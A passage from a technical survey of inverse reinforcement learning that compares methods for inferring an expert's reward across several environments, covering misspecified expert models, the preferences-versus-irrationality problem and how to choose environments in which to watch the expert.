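$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{n_2}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ differ between the methods and grow when the data cover the relevant states and actions poorly. The guaranteed loss of the resulting policy is proportional to the square root of this bound, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data from both environments. The main analysis treats the expert's policy as known, and the bounds compare the learner with the best policy for the anchored reward. They limit the loss under the true reward only if the anchor is correct.

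Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. With 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target, the coupled method reduced the squared error of the target's state values from the modular method's 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A planner only needs to rank the actions correctly, and the modular method ranked them almost as well despite its poor value estimates.

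### Planning with a posterior

A Bayesian learner that is still uncertain about the reward can minimise its expected loss in the new environment by planning with the posterior mean reward, just as it can in a single environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* contains a version of this result that also covers limits on the policy's cost.

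The policy with the lowest expected loss can still risk a large loss. In the corridors example, suppose the learner starts with independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then sees unlimited demonstrations in environment 1. Its posterior mean for B's reward is −0.09, so in environment 2 it goes left, into the dead end. The expected loss is 0.19, compared with 0.26 for going right. But the learner assigns a 45 percent probability to B's reward being positive, and if that reward is 1, as in the example, going left produces a loss of 0.729.

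This information is in the full posterior but not in its mean. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses samples from the posterior to bound the loss of any given policy at a chosen confidence level. In the corridor example, the learner is 95 percent sure that going left loses at most 0.86. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, this bound would be 1.80. No data from environment 1 could show which bound is more realistic.

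### Averaging without prior knowledge

A learner with no prior knowledge might use the uniform prior of Ramachandran and Amir. Lazzati and Metelli object in their paper on reward centroids that this prior makes some expert policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They replace it with a uniform distribution over rewards whose optimal values and advantages stay within fixed bounds. In the observed environment, this distribution makes all policies equally probable, apart from softmax policies that give some action a probability below a chosen minimum.

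The centroid is the average of the rewards in this set that fit the expert. For a soft-optimal expert, every reward that fits is $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)$ plus a shaping term. The bounds on $v$ are symmetric around zero, so the shaping terms average to zero and the centroid is $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)$. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the centroid is proportional to $\log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\max_b \pi(b \mid s)\big)$. For a perfect expert, it can be written as 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, in every state the expert visits. The learner can estimate all three centroids from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics.

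These formulas reward the learner for copying the expert. In environment 2 of the two-button example, a learner that starts in $y$ and plans with any of them moves to $x$ and stays there, so it earns 1 out of a possible 10. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour in simulations on a grid where the arrow actions had reversed effects. The resulting policies closely resembled one designed to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. Lazzati and Metelli compared the policies' behaviour but did not measure how much true reward they earned.

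The averaging itself is correct. If the reward can depend on actions in any way, an expert who likes certain buttons is as plausible as one who likes $y$, and repeating the expert's actions is a reasonable compromise. If the reward is known to depend only on the state, the learner can do much better, because it can infer from environment 1 alone that the expert prefers $y$.

### Preparing for the worst reward

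Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drop the prior altogether. The learner considers every reward in the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ and picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}}\ \big[J^*(R) - J^{\pi}(R)\big],$$

where $J^{\pi}(R)$ is the return of $\pi$ in the new environment and $J^*(R)$ is the best possible return there. They call the resulting worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for this use. Unlike a rank test, it measures how much the ambiguity could cost.

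Even with the same demonstrations, the answer depends on which rewards the learner allows, as we can see by applying the rule to the corridors. After unlimited observation of environment 1, the feasible rewards satisfy $0.9\,R(A) - 0.729\,R(B) = 0.171$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in their paper, going right in environment 2 never loses anything, so the uninformativeness is zero. If rewards can lie between −1 and 1, B might be worth 1 or −1, so the robust learner goes right with probability one half, and its worst-case loss is 0.36.

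The learner can use the same approach to choose a reward instead of a policy. The reward with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the feasible set, so the learner may choose a reward that doesn't fit the demonstrations.

Finding the robust policy is computationally hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating the difference in return between two given policies. It can combine demonstrations from several environments, as long as each expert's shortfall from the optimum has a known bound. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward allows, and outputs their midpoint.

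In their example, an agent drives along a three-lane road with objects on it, and the learner has six pieces of feedback about which objects a person likes. The feasible differences in return ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy was better. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

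## When the assumptions about the expert are wrong

Planning for the worst reward in the feasible set protects the learner from ambiguity, but not from a false model of the expert, because the model determines which rewards are in the set. Every method so far makes assumptions about how the expert chooses, what it knows and how reliable it is, and real experts violate all of them. Some violations are harmless, but others can reverse the inferred preferences. A second environment can expose some of these errors, but using one adds the assumption that the expert stays the same in both environments.

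### An expert who is more careful than assumed

In the corridors, a careful expert who likes both places has a $\beta$ of 50, but the learner assumes a $\beta$ of 5. After ten of the expert's trips in environment 1, the learner is 97 percent sure of "A only". Only trips in environment 2 correct the mistake.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that if the expert is Boltzmann-rational and only the learner's $\beta$ is wrong, then with unlimited data the inferred reward ranks all policies in the observed environment correctly. The theorem assumes that rewards can take any size, so a learner whose $\beta$ is ten times too small can compensate with rewards ten times too large. For example, a reward of 10 for both A and B explains the careful expert perfectly. The corridor learner couldn't do this because its candidate rewards were all 0 or 1, so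 it chose "A only" as the closest match. A prior that limits the size of rewards can therefore turn a harmless error about $\beta$ into an error about preferences.

In their work on choosing environments, Villin and colleagues limit the size of the reward, so their learner can't always compensate by rescaling it. In an appendix, they extend their transfer guarantees to experts who don't fit the assumed model, for example because $\beta$ is wrong. All the guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

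### The wrong choice rule

People don't follow any of the standard choice models exactly. Skalse and Abate cite a study that found observable differences between human data and data generated from these models. For each model, Skalse and Abate worked out which other rules the expert could follow without misleading a learner with unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

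| Learner's model | Experts for whom it still finds the optimal policies | Experts for whom it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | Only those who fit the model | None, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | All who take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational experts with any $\beta$ |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Soft-optimal experts with any $\beta$ |

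The true $\beta$ may depend on the expert's reward, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes for the soft-optimal model.

The middle row is reassuring because the expert doesn't have to follow anything like a softmax. But a soft-optimal expert can still violate the condition, since it may prefer a worse action that leads to more options. Suppose that, at the earlier junction with two rooms, the single option in the first room is worth 1.1 and the two options in the second room are worth 1 each. The first room is better, but a soft-optimal expert with $\beta = 1$ chooses the second 63 percent of the time. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that the second room contains something better.

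Both standards also apply only to the environment in which the learner watched the expert. Consider an expert who likes A and B equally and takes the better corridor 90 percent of the time, regardless of how much better it is. It goes left in environment 1 as often as it goes right in environment 2, so a Boltzmann learner infers that the better corridor is better by the same amount in both. With $\beta = 5$, the only rewards that fit are $R(A) = 0.98$ and $R(B) = 0.60$. They imply the correct action in both environments. But if the corridors swap lengths, so that B is one step away and A is three, the learner goes to A when it should go to B.

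Watching the expert in this third environment would expose the error, because no values of $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ make a Boltzmann-rational expert choose the better corridor 90 percent of the time in all three environments.

### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the dynamics by either standard. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call this somewhat surprising for the discount factor, which researchers often choose fairly arbitrarily.

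A yes-or-no standard can't distinguish a small error in the inferred reward from a large one, so Skalse and Abate later measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They use a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. At that distance, the two standardised rewards are 60 degrees apart as vectors.

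The reason is that a reward can contain large terms that cancel. Suppose pressing a button wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability. The learner can add this bet to any reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. If the real probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, the bet is worth 20, which may outweigh everything else in the reward. Similarly, a gain of 900 now and a loss of 1,000 one step later cancel when $\gamma = 0.9$, but are worth a total of 10 when $\gamma = 0.89$.

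They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can have equally bad effects under any choice model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. Two experts with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny error is enough to mistake one for the other.

These are worst cases, and the learner can avoid many of them by restricting the rewards it considers. In the corridors, only A and B can carry a reward, so the reward can't include large terms that cancel out. If the expert's discount factor is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9, the learner mistakes the expert's impatience for a preference and infers from the two environments that A is worth 27 percent more than B. If the expert's discount factor is 0.89, the error is only 2 percent. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions as a possible solution, but warn that the restricted set has to contain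 the true reward.

### Experts with false beliefs

An expert can plan well and still act badly because it is wrong about the environment. Suppose ten people who like both A and B each make one trip in environment 1, and ten others with the same tastes each make one trip in environment 2. The second group doesn't know about the wall, so in both environments seven go left and three go right. A learner with $\beta = 5$ that assumes everyone knows about the wall favours "A only" over "both" by about 84,000 to 1, because under that assumption people who like B would almost never walk into a dead end.

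The learner could also consider whether the second group planned as if there were no wall. If it gives that false belief the same prior probability as correct beliefs, it favours "both" with the false belief over "A only" with correct beliefs by about 4,000 to 1.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general method. They estimate the reward and the expert's own model of the dynamics, $\hat T$, at the same time, by maximising

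$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where the average is over the recorded steps and $\hat\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for an expert who believes $\hat T$. The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the expert's actions. The second measures how well the beliefs match what really happened. The number $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the learner thinks the expert's beliefs are.

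Without the second term, the learner couldn't tell whether an expert takes an action because the outcome is very good or because the expert wrongly thinks a good outcome is likely. Wei and colleagues say their prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent". The learner still has to choose $\lambda$ and can't determine the right value from the demonstrations alone.

A large $\lambda$ also turned out to have an unexpected benefit. The estimated dynamics then have to match the recorded transitions but are otherwise unconstrained. Maximising the likelihood makes them pessimistic in situations the data don't cover, so the learner plans for bad outcomes there. On simulated robots, the resulting algorithms outperformed the best existing methods that learn from recorded data. But this advantage comes from treating the expert as well informed, so it is only weak evidence that the method can detect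 an expert's false beliefs.

Their performance bound shows how much errors in the dynamics can hurt performance. The term for the policy error is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the term for the dynamics error is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these factors are 10 and 90.

### Demonstrators with unequal skill

Kim and colleagues argue against giving each demonstrator their own $\beta$ when several people provide demonstrations, because a maximum-likelihood learner tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a common mistake. Their own learner keeps every reward consistent with a declared bound on each person's shortfall. They constructed cases in which its guaranteed error becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method with a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator stays a fixed distance from the right answer.

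In the corridor example, a bound on the expert's average loss can replace a model of how the expert chooses. Suppose the expert goes left in environment 1 on 70 percent of its trips. Its average loss per trip is $0.3 \times 0.171 \approx 0.05$ under "both", $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ under "A only", and $0.7 \times 0.729 \approx 0.51$ under "B only". If the learner knows that the expert loses at most 0.1 per trip on average, it can rule out all but "both", whatever rule produced the expert's mistakes.

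Kim and colleagues also prove a sufficient, but not necessary, condition for another demonstrator to help. They consider non-negative rewards that sum to one over all state-action pairs. If the earlier demonstrators covered $k$ pairs and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of its discounted time on other pairs, the set of possible rewards shrinks whenever the new demonstrator's bound is below $\alpha/k$. With 50 pairs covered and 20 percent of the time spent elsewhere, the bound has to be below 0.004 to meet this condition, so the new demonstrator has to be very good.

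None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal, as long as, for every badly wrong reward, at least one of them would be further from optimal under that reward than their bound allows. The bounds are hard to determine. A supervisor may know that one operator is better than another, but probably doesn't know how much discounted reward each falls short of the optimum.

### Information missing from the record

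Sometimes an expert looks unreliable only because the record omits something the expert could see. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who always choose Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for those with high blood pressure. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure and nobody recorded blood pressure, a learner will infer that Treatment B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice 25 percent of the time.

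With several environments, this can also make experts who share a reward appear to have different ones. If 60 percent of patients at a second hospital have low blood pressure, its doctors seem to prefer Treatment A, even though they follow the same rule as the doctors at the first.

Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing from the record for the experts to have acted almost optimally. They fit one reward to all the recorded episodes, freeze it, and then give each episode its own adjustments to that reward, with a penalty on their size. The adjustments are local, so they also indicate where in the record information is missing.

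In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether the agent should turn left or right at one point. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted 68 percent of the actions around that point, and the new method predicted 99.6 percent. The average size of the adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden variable and 2.7 with two independent ones. When a single hidden variable controlled two turns, the size was 1.1, so it increased with the amount of missing information rather than the number of decisions that information affected.

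They then used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure:

| What the learner sees | Accuracy without adjustments | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The last column is the most useful, since giving the learner relevant measurements shrinks the adjustments, while giving it irrelevant ones hardly changes them. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the method fits each episode's adjustments to the same actions that it then predicts. It would do well even if the doctors had simply made mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume that the experts are nearly optimal, so their method attributes every apparent mistake to missing information.

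### Preferences or irrationality

The same behaviour can thus come from a preference, a mistake, a false belief or a missing measurement. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can separate an expert's preferences from its irrationality. Their argument has six steps:

1. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all of the expert's biases.
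2. Observation can reveal, at most, the expert's policy.
3. For every reward there is a planner that produces this policy. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes something. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short extra program can compute the policy and build a degenerate explanation from it. One such explanation is an expert who wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. Another is a short-sighted expert who gets a reward for each action it happens to take. These are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
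5. If a planner and a reward fit, so do the opposite reward and a planner that first reverses whatever reward it receives. The two explanations are about equally complex.
6. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. Irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, for instance, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

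The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth holds only for programming languages in which the extra programs are short. The sixth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person. But the fifth step is damaging even without the sixth, because a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

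In the corridors, an expert with $\beta = 5$ and a reward of 1 at each place behaves exactly like one with $\beta = -5$ and a reward of −1 at each. The second expert dislikes both places and reliably makes the worse choice. Nearly everyone who uses the Boltzmann rule requires $\beta$ to be positive. This is a sensible assumption, but demonstrations can't justify it.

### Whether more environments help

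If the expert acts differently in a second environment, that rules out some of the degenerate explanations, such as the expert simply preferring certain actions.

The hypothesis that the expert wants nothing is harder to rule out. The planner in this hypothesis can output a different policy for each environment, so a learner that allows any planner can explain any new behaviour without changing its estimate of the reward. This planner can also contain the true planner and the true reward as a hidden subroutine, so it need only be slightly longer than the true explanation, however many environments there are.

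The reversed explanation can't be ruled out either, because it makes the same predictions everywhere. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which discusses the paper, compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this has no practical importance, because physicists could use either one. For a learner that acts on the expert's behalf, the choice matters, because the opposite reward would lead it to do the opposite of what the expert wants.

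Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to use several environments in this way. They assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments and that the planner is simple. They acknowledge that these assumptions aren't enough, because of the reversed explanation. They also call the first assumption strong, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

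### Learning how the expert plans

The learner therefore needs some information about the expert that doesn't come from the expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such information normative assumptions. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree.

Shah and colleagues considered two assumptions: that the expert is close to optimal, and that the learner knows the expert's reward in some tasks. To illustrate the second with the corridors, suppose the learner knows that an expert values A and B at 1 each, and sees it go left on 70 percent of its trips in environment 1. The log-odds of going left are then about 0.85, and dividing by the gap of 0.171 gives a $\beta$ of about 5, with the right sign. The learner can use this value when it watches the same expert pursue unknown rewards.

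"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) tried to learn the whole planner, rather than just one number, by training a neural network to imitate simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to nearby temptations. Learning the planner led to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned so imprecisely that exact planning with a slightly wrong model of the person did much better. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this part of the result may not hold today, but a better network would not remove the need for known rewards or near-optimal behavior.

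A more modest approach is to model one specific bias. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who plan with familiar routines. A taxi driver might reach a landmark by first driving to their workplace next to it, because they know the way. A standard Bayesian learner could infer that the driver enjoys the detour. Including such routines in the likelihood restored the accuracy of the inferred rewards in a simulated taxi task. It also greatly improved predictions of the article that players were trying to reach in a Wikipedia navigation game. However, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of places that routines can lead to.

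Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, generalise this approach. The analyst fixes some parts of the decision process and infers the others, such as how optimistic a doctor's beliefs are. They agree that the analyst has to fix something, but argue that it doesn't have to be perfect rationality.

If the learner knows the bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever their preferences, so the learner finds out nothing about those preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner where that reward is.

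### Decisions under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found another source of information in decisions where nobody could be sure of the right answer. Their setting, inverse decision theory, consists of separate yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is $c$ for treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ for failing to treat a sick one, and the learner has to infer $c$.

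If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected loss of $(1-q)c$ and not treating has one of $q(1-c)$. The doctor should therefore treat when $q \ge c$. If the doctor starts treating at a risk of 20 percent, then $c = 0.2$, and missing a heart attack is four times as bad as treating needlessly.

When every case is clear, doctors with very different values of $c$ make the same decisions, so the learner can't find $c$ however many decisions it sees. When some cases are uncertain, the number of decisions needed to estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are, so halving the error takes only twice as many decisions.

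Each patient is like a small environment with its own probabilities, and the same costs apply to all of them. Seeing more clear cases adds no information, just like watching a perfect expert repeat trips in environment 1.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow the expert to be somewhat irrational. A doctor may ignore some test results and use the best rule based on the others. The learner can still find $c$ exactly if it is given which results the doctor uses. It can also do so without this information if a smoothness condition holds.

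This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes the reversed explanation. They also assume that the doctor knows the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks every risk below 50 percent is twice as high as it is, and treats when they think the risk is at least 40 percent. This doctor starts treating at a true risk of 20 percent, so the learner would infer $c = 0.2$ when the correct value is 0.4.

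### When the expert changes between environments

Multiplying the likelihoods from several environments requires the expert's reward and choice rule to stay the same across them, but experts are often less reliable in unfamiliar environments. Suppose an expert who likes both A and B has a $\beta$ of 5 in environment 1, which it knows well, and a $\beta$ of 1 in environment 2, where it goes right only 67 percent of the time. A learner that uses $\beta = 5$ throughout infers a reward of 0.35 for A and 0.20 for B, because it interprets the expert's mistakes in environment 2 as a lack of interest in B.

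A task with a known reward in each environment would show whether the expert's reliability has changed.

An expert may also learn while the learner watches. Suppose the expert goes left into the dead end on its first three trips in environment 2, then discovers that the dead end is permanent and goes right on the next seven. With $\beta = 5$, the ten trips together favour "A only" over "both" by about 71 to 1, but the last seven alone favour "both" by about 107 to 1.

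The product likelihood is the same for any order of the trips, so the learner can't use it to detect this pattern, but can check the order directly. If the expert's policy had been constant, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and only one of them puts all three "lefts" first. In larger environments, the learner can also compare early and late trips, and leave out the early ones if they differ.

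Third, the expert may want different things in different environments. If the reward can depend on actions, one environment can't reveal this or any other error, but a second makes a test possible. For example, Rolland and colleagues generated random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. In such a pair, the two policies contain 144 independent numbers, while the reward has only 89 that affect behaviour. If the model is right, the remaining 55 policy numbers must be consistent with the other 89.

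Such a test can still miss a change in preferences. In the two-button example, the buttons swap effects between environments, so an expert who prefers $y$ in environment 1 and $x$ in environment 2 presses the same buttons in both. A constant reward for pressing those buttons fits this behavior perfectly. If the learner allows only rewards that depend on the state, no single reward fits, because $y$ would have to be both better and worse than $x$.

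With three or more environments, the learner can infer the reward from all but one and predict the expert's behaviour in the one it left out. A bad prediction shows that some assumption is false, and the pattern of errors can help identify which one. Lower reliability should affect the expert's choices throughout the unfamiliar environment, while ignorance of a wall should affect only the choices for which the wall matters. Both effects should fade as the expert gains experience, but a real difference in preferences should persist.

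## Choosing the environments in which to watch the expert

An expert's time usually costs more than changing the environment, so a learner that can choose where it watches the expert should avoid environments in which it already knows what the expert will do. The best choice among the others depends on the learner's aim, because watching the expert in an environment can reveal a lot about the reward without helping the learner act better.

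### Designing environments freely

Amin and Singh asked how many environments a learner needs if it can set every transition probability. They assumed a perfect expert whose action the learner can see in every state. Their method starts with a knockout tournament to find the state with the highest reward. The learner pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the expert can stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The expert's choice shows which state has the higher reward. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the state with the lowest reward.

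The learner then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave and offers a gamble in every other state. The expert can stay where it is, or take an action that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, the expert takes the gamble when the current state's reward is below $1-\alpha$. The learner adjusts $\alpha$ separately in each state, so every new environment halves each state's range of possible rewards.

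The number of environments needed grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, 20 environments are enough, with 7 for each of the two tournaments and 6 for the gambles.

Few real environments allow this much freedom. Someone who builds mazes can add walls, but can't make a step in one corner lead to the opposite corner. The expert also has to know every $\alpha$ and never make a mistake. An expert who follows a softmax rule would choose almost at random when the two options are nearly equal, so the learner would have to watch the same choice many times.

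### Offering known rewards

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner change the reward as well as the environment. The human's reward has an unknown part, which is the same in every task, and a known part specific to each task. In parking a car, for example, the known part rewards getting into the space, and the unknown part includes a penalty for blocking in neighbouring cars.

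If the learner can set the known part of the reward, it needs only one environment. In each state, the expert can either stay or leave for a reference state with a total reward of 0. It stays if the unknown reward plus the known bonus is positive. By varying the bonuses, the learner can search for all the unknown rewards at once. If these lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01, however many states there are.

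Known bonuses also reveal how strong a preference is, which a perfect expert's choices normally don't show. In environment 1 of the corridors, a perfect expert who values A and B at 1 each always goes left. If the learner gradually raises a bonus at B, the expert switches to the right when the bonus reaches about 0.23. The learner can then infer that $0.9\,R(A) - 0.729\,R(B) = 0.171$. Without the bonus, it could learn this only from an expert who makes mistakes at a known rate. Even with the bonus, the learner can't determine $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ separately, because environment 1 offers only this one choice.

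### When someone else sets the tasks

The same paper also considers a learner that cannot choose its tasks, which may arrive in the worst possible order. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, it surprises the human, who then demonstrates what to do. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible, and plans with the reward at its centre. After a surprise, it knows that the human's policy beats its own under the true reward, although not under the central one. It can therefore cut the ellipsoid through the centre, discard the wrong half and fit a new ellipsoid around the rest. Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values. Rewards very close to the true one always survive,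 so the cuts must eventually stop. The number of surprises is at most

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ten unknown values between −1 and 1 and a tolerated average loss of 0.1 per step, this is about 1,065. In the worst case, any algorithm will face a number of surprises at least proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The bound limits how many times the learner surprises the human, but not when. If the same task comes up a thousand times, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the human again. It may still have learned very little about the reward when a different task arrives.

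A second version needs only single trajectories instead of complete policies. The human watches the learner act, stops it at the first action that loses more than $\varepsilon$, and demonstrates from that state. Demonstrating from the beginning would be less useful, because a good demonstrator might never reach the state where the learner went wrong. The bound for this version is larger by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

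### Shrinking the set of possible rewards

More often, the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments. Amin and Singh, still assuming a perfect expert, measure progress by the volume of the feasible set. For each environment, they compute the smallest reduction in volume that any possible expert behaviour could produce, then greedily choose the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

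The greedy rule accounts only for the next step, but it loses little by doing so. Because the feasible set only shrinks, an environment can never remove more volume later than it would have removed earlier. Amin and Singh use this property to compare the greedy rule with the best possible strategy. If the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule removes at least that volume minus $\varepsilon$ with $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the starting volume. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent of $V$, the greedy rule needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy.

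This guarantee is weaker than it looks when there are many states, because volume is a poor measure of accuracy. A 100-dimensional cube with 1 percent of the original volume still has sides 95 percent as long. To halve every side, the learner has to reduce the volume by a factor of $2^{100}$, and the greedy rule may then need 69 times as many environments as the best strategy.

The greedy rule worked much better than this in practice. Amin and Singh simulated an expert on a grid of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. They chose each maze from ten random candidates and measured the largest error in the reward of any square. After 25 mazes, this error averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97. A learner that missed one of the small rewards entirely would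 have an error near 1, so the difference matters. With only one maze, even the best of 100 gave an error above 5.

### Looking for the largest expected loss

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the learner's posterior to find an environment in which its current knowledge isn't good enough. A policy's expected loss under the posterior is called its Bayesian regret. The learner picks the environment, with dynamics $T$, that solves

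$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P(R \mid D)}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

The inner minimum is easy to find, because the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. The outer maximum selects the environment where this policy's expected loss is largest.

Under this rule, the learner tends to avoid environments in which the expert can't achieve anything. If walls block every goal, all policies do about equally badly, so its regret is low whichever one it picks. The learner also ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect any decision, such as the reward of a square that no good policy would visit. If the maximin regret falls to zero, the posterior mean gives an optimal policy in every available environment, provided that the posterior hasn't excluded the true reward.

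When the designer can choose the transitions in each state independently, a modified form of value iteration efficiently finds the environment in which to watch the expert. Otherwise, the learner has to try a sample of environments.

Buening and colleagues first tested the rule in a maze with three goals worth 1 each and patches of lava worth −1. The learner could move the walls but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the expert in a single fixed maze found only the nearest goal. A learner given random mazes also missed some goals, and in some of those mazes no goal could be reached. The paper shows only example mazes for each method, so these results are illustrations rather than measurements.

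They then tried simulated robots and a continuous maze, using AIRL-ME, the adversarial method with one reward network for all environments. AIRL-ME has no posterior, so they instead used a set of separate reward estimates, one from each environment seen so far. For the next environment, they chose the one where the joint estimate did worst compared with the separate estimates.

Each method received 50 demonstrations. Methods that used several environments chose 10 environments for the maze and 5 for each robot, from a set of 20. The table shows average scores in 10 new environments, where 0 is the score for random behaviour and 100 is the expert's score.

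| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |
| GAIL, an adversarial imitation method | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |

For the robots, most of the improvement over a single environment came from using several, even if they were chosen at random. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah random choices did slightly better, though by less than the margin of error.

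Copying the expert worked best on Swimmer. The test environments changed gravity and the robot's body, but the same swimming motion evidently still worked, so inferring the reward gave no advantage. A score of 130 means that the experts whose performance was set to 100 were not optimal in those environments.

### Looking for the most information

A learner that wants to know the reward itself can pick the environment that should reduce its uncertainty most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose the expected information gain for this purpose. For an environment $E$ and a future demonstration $\tau$, it is

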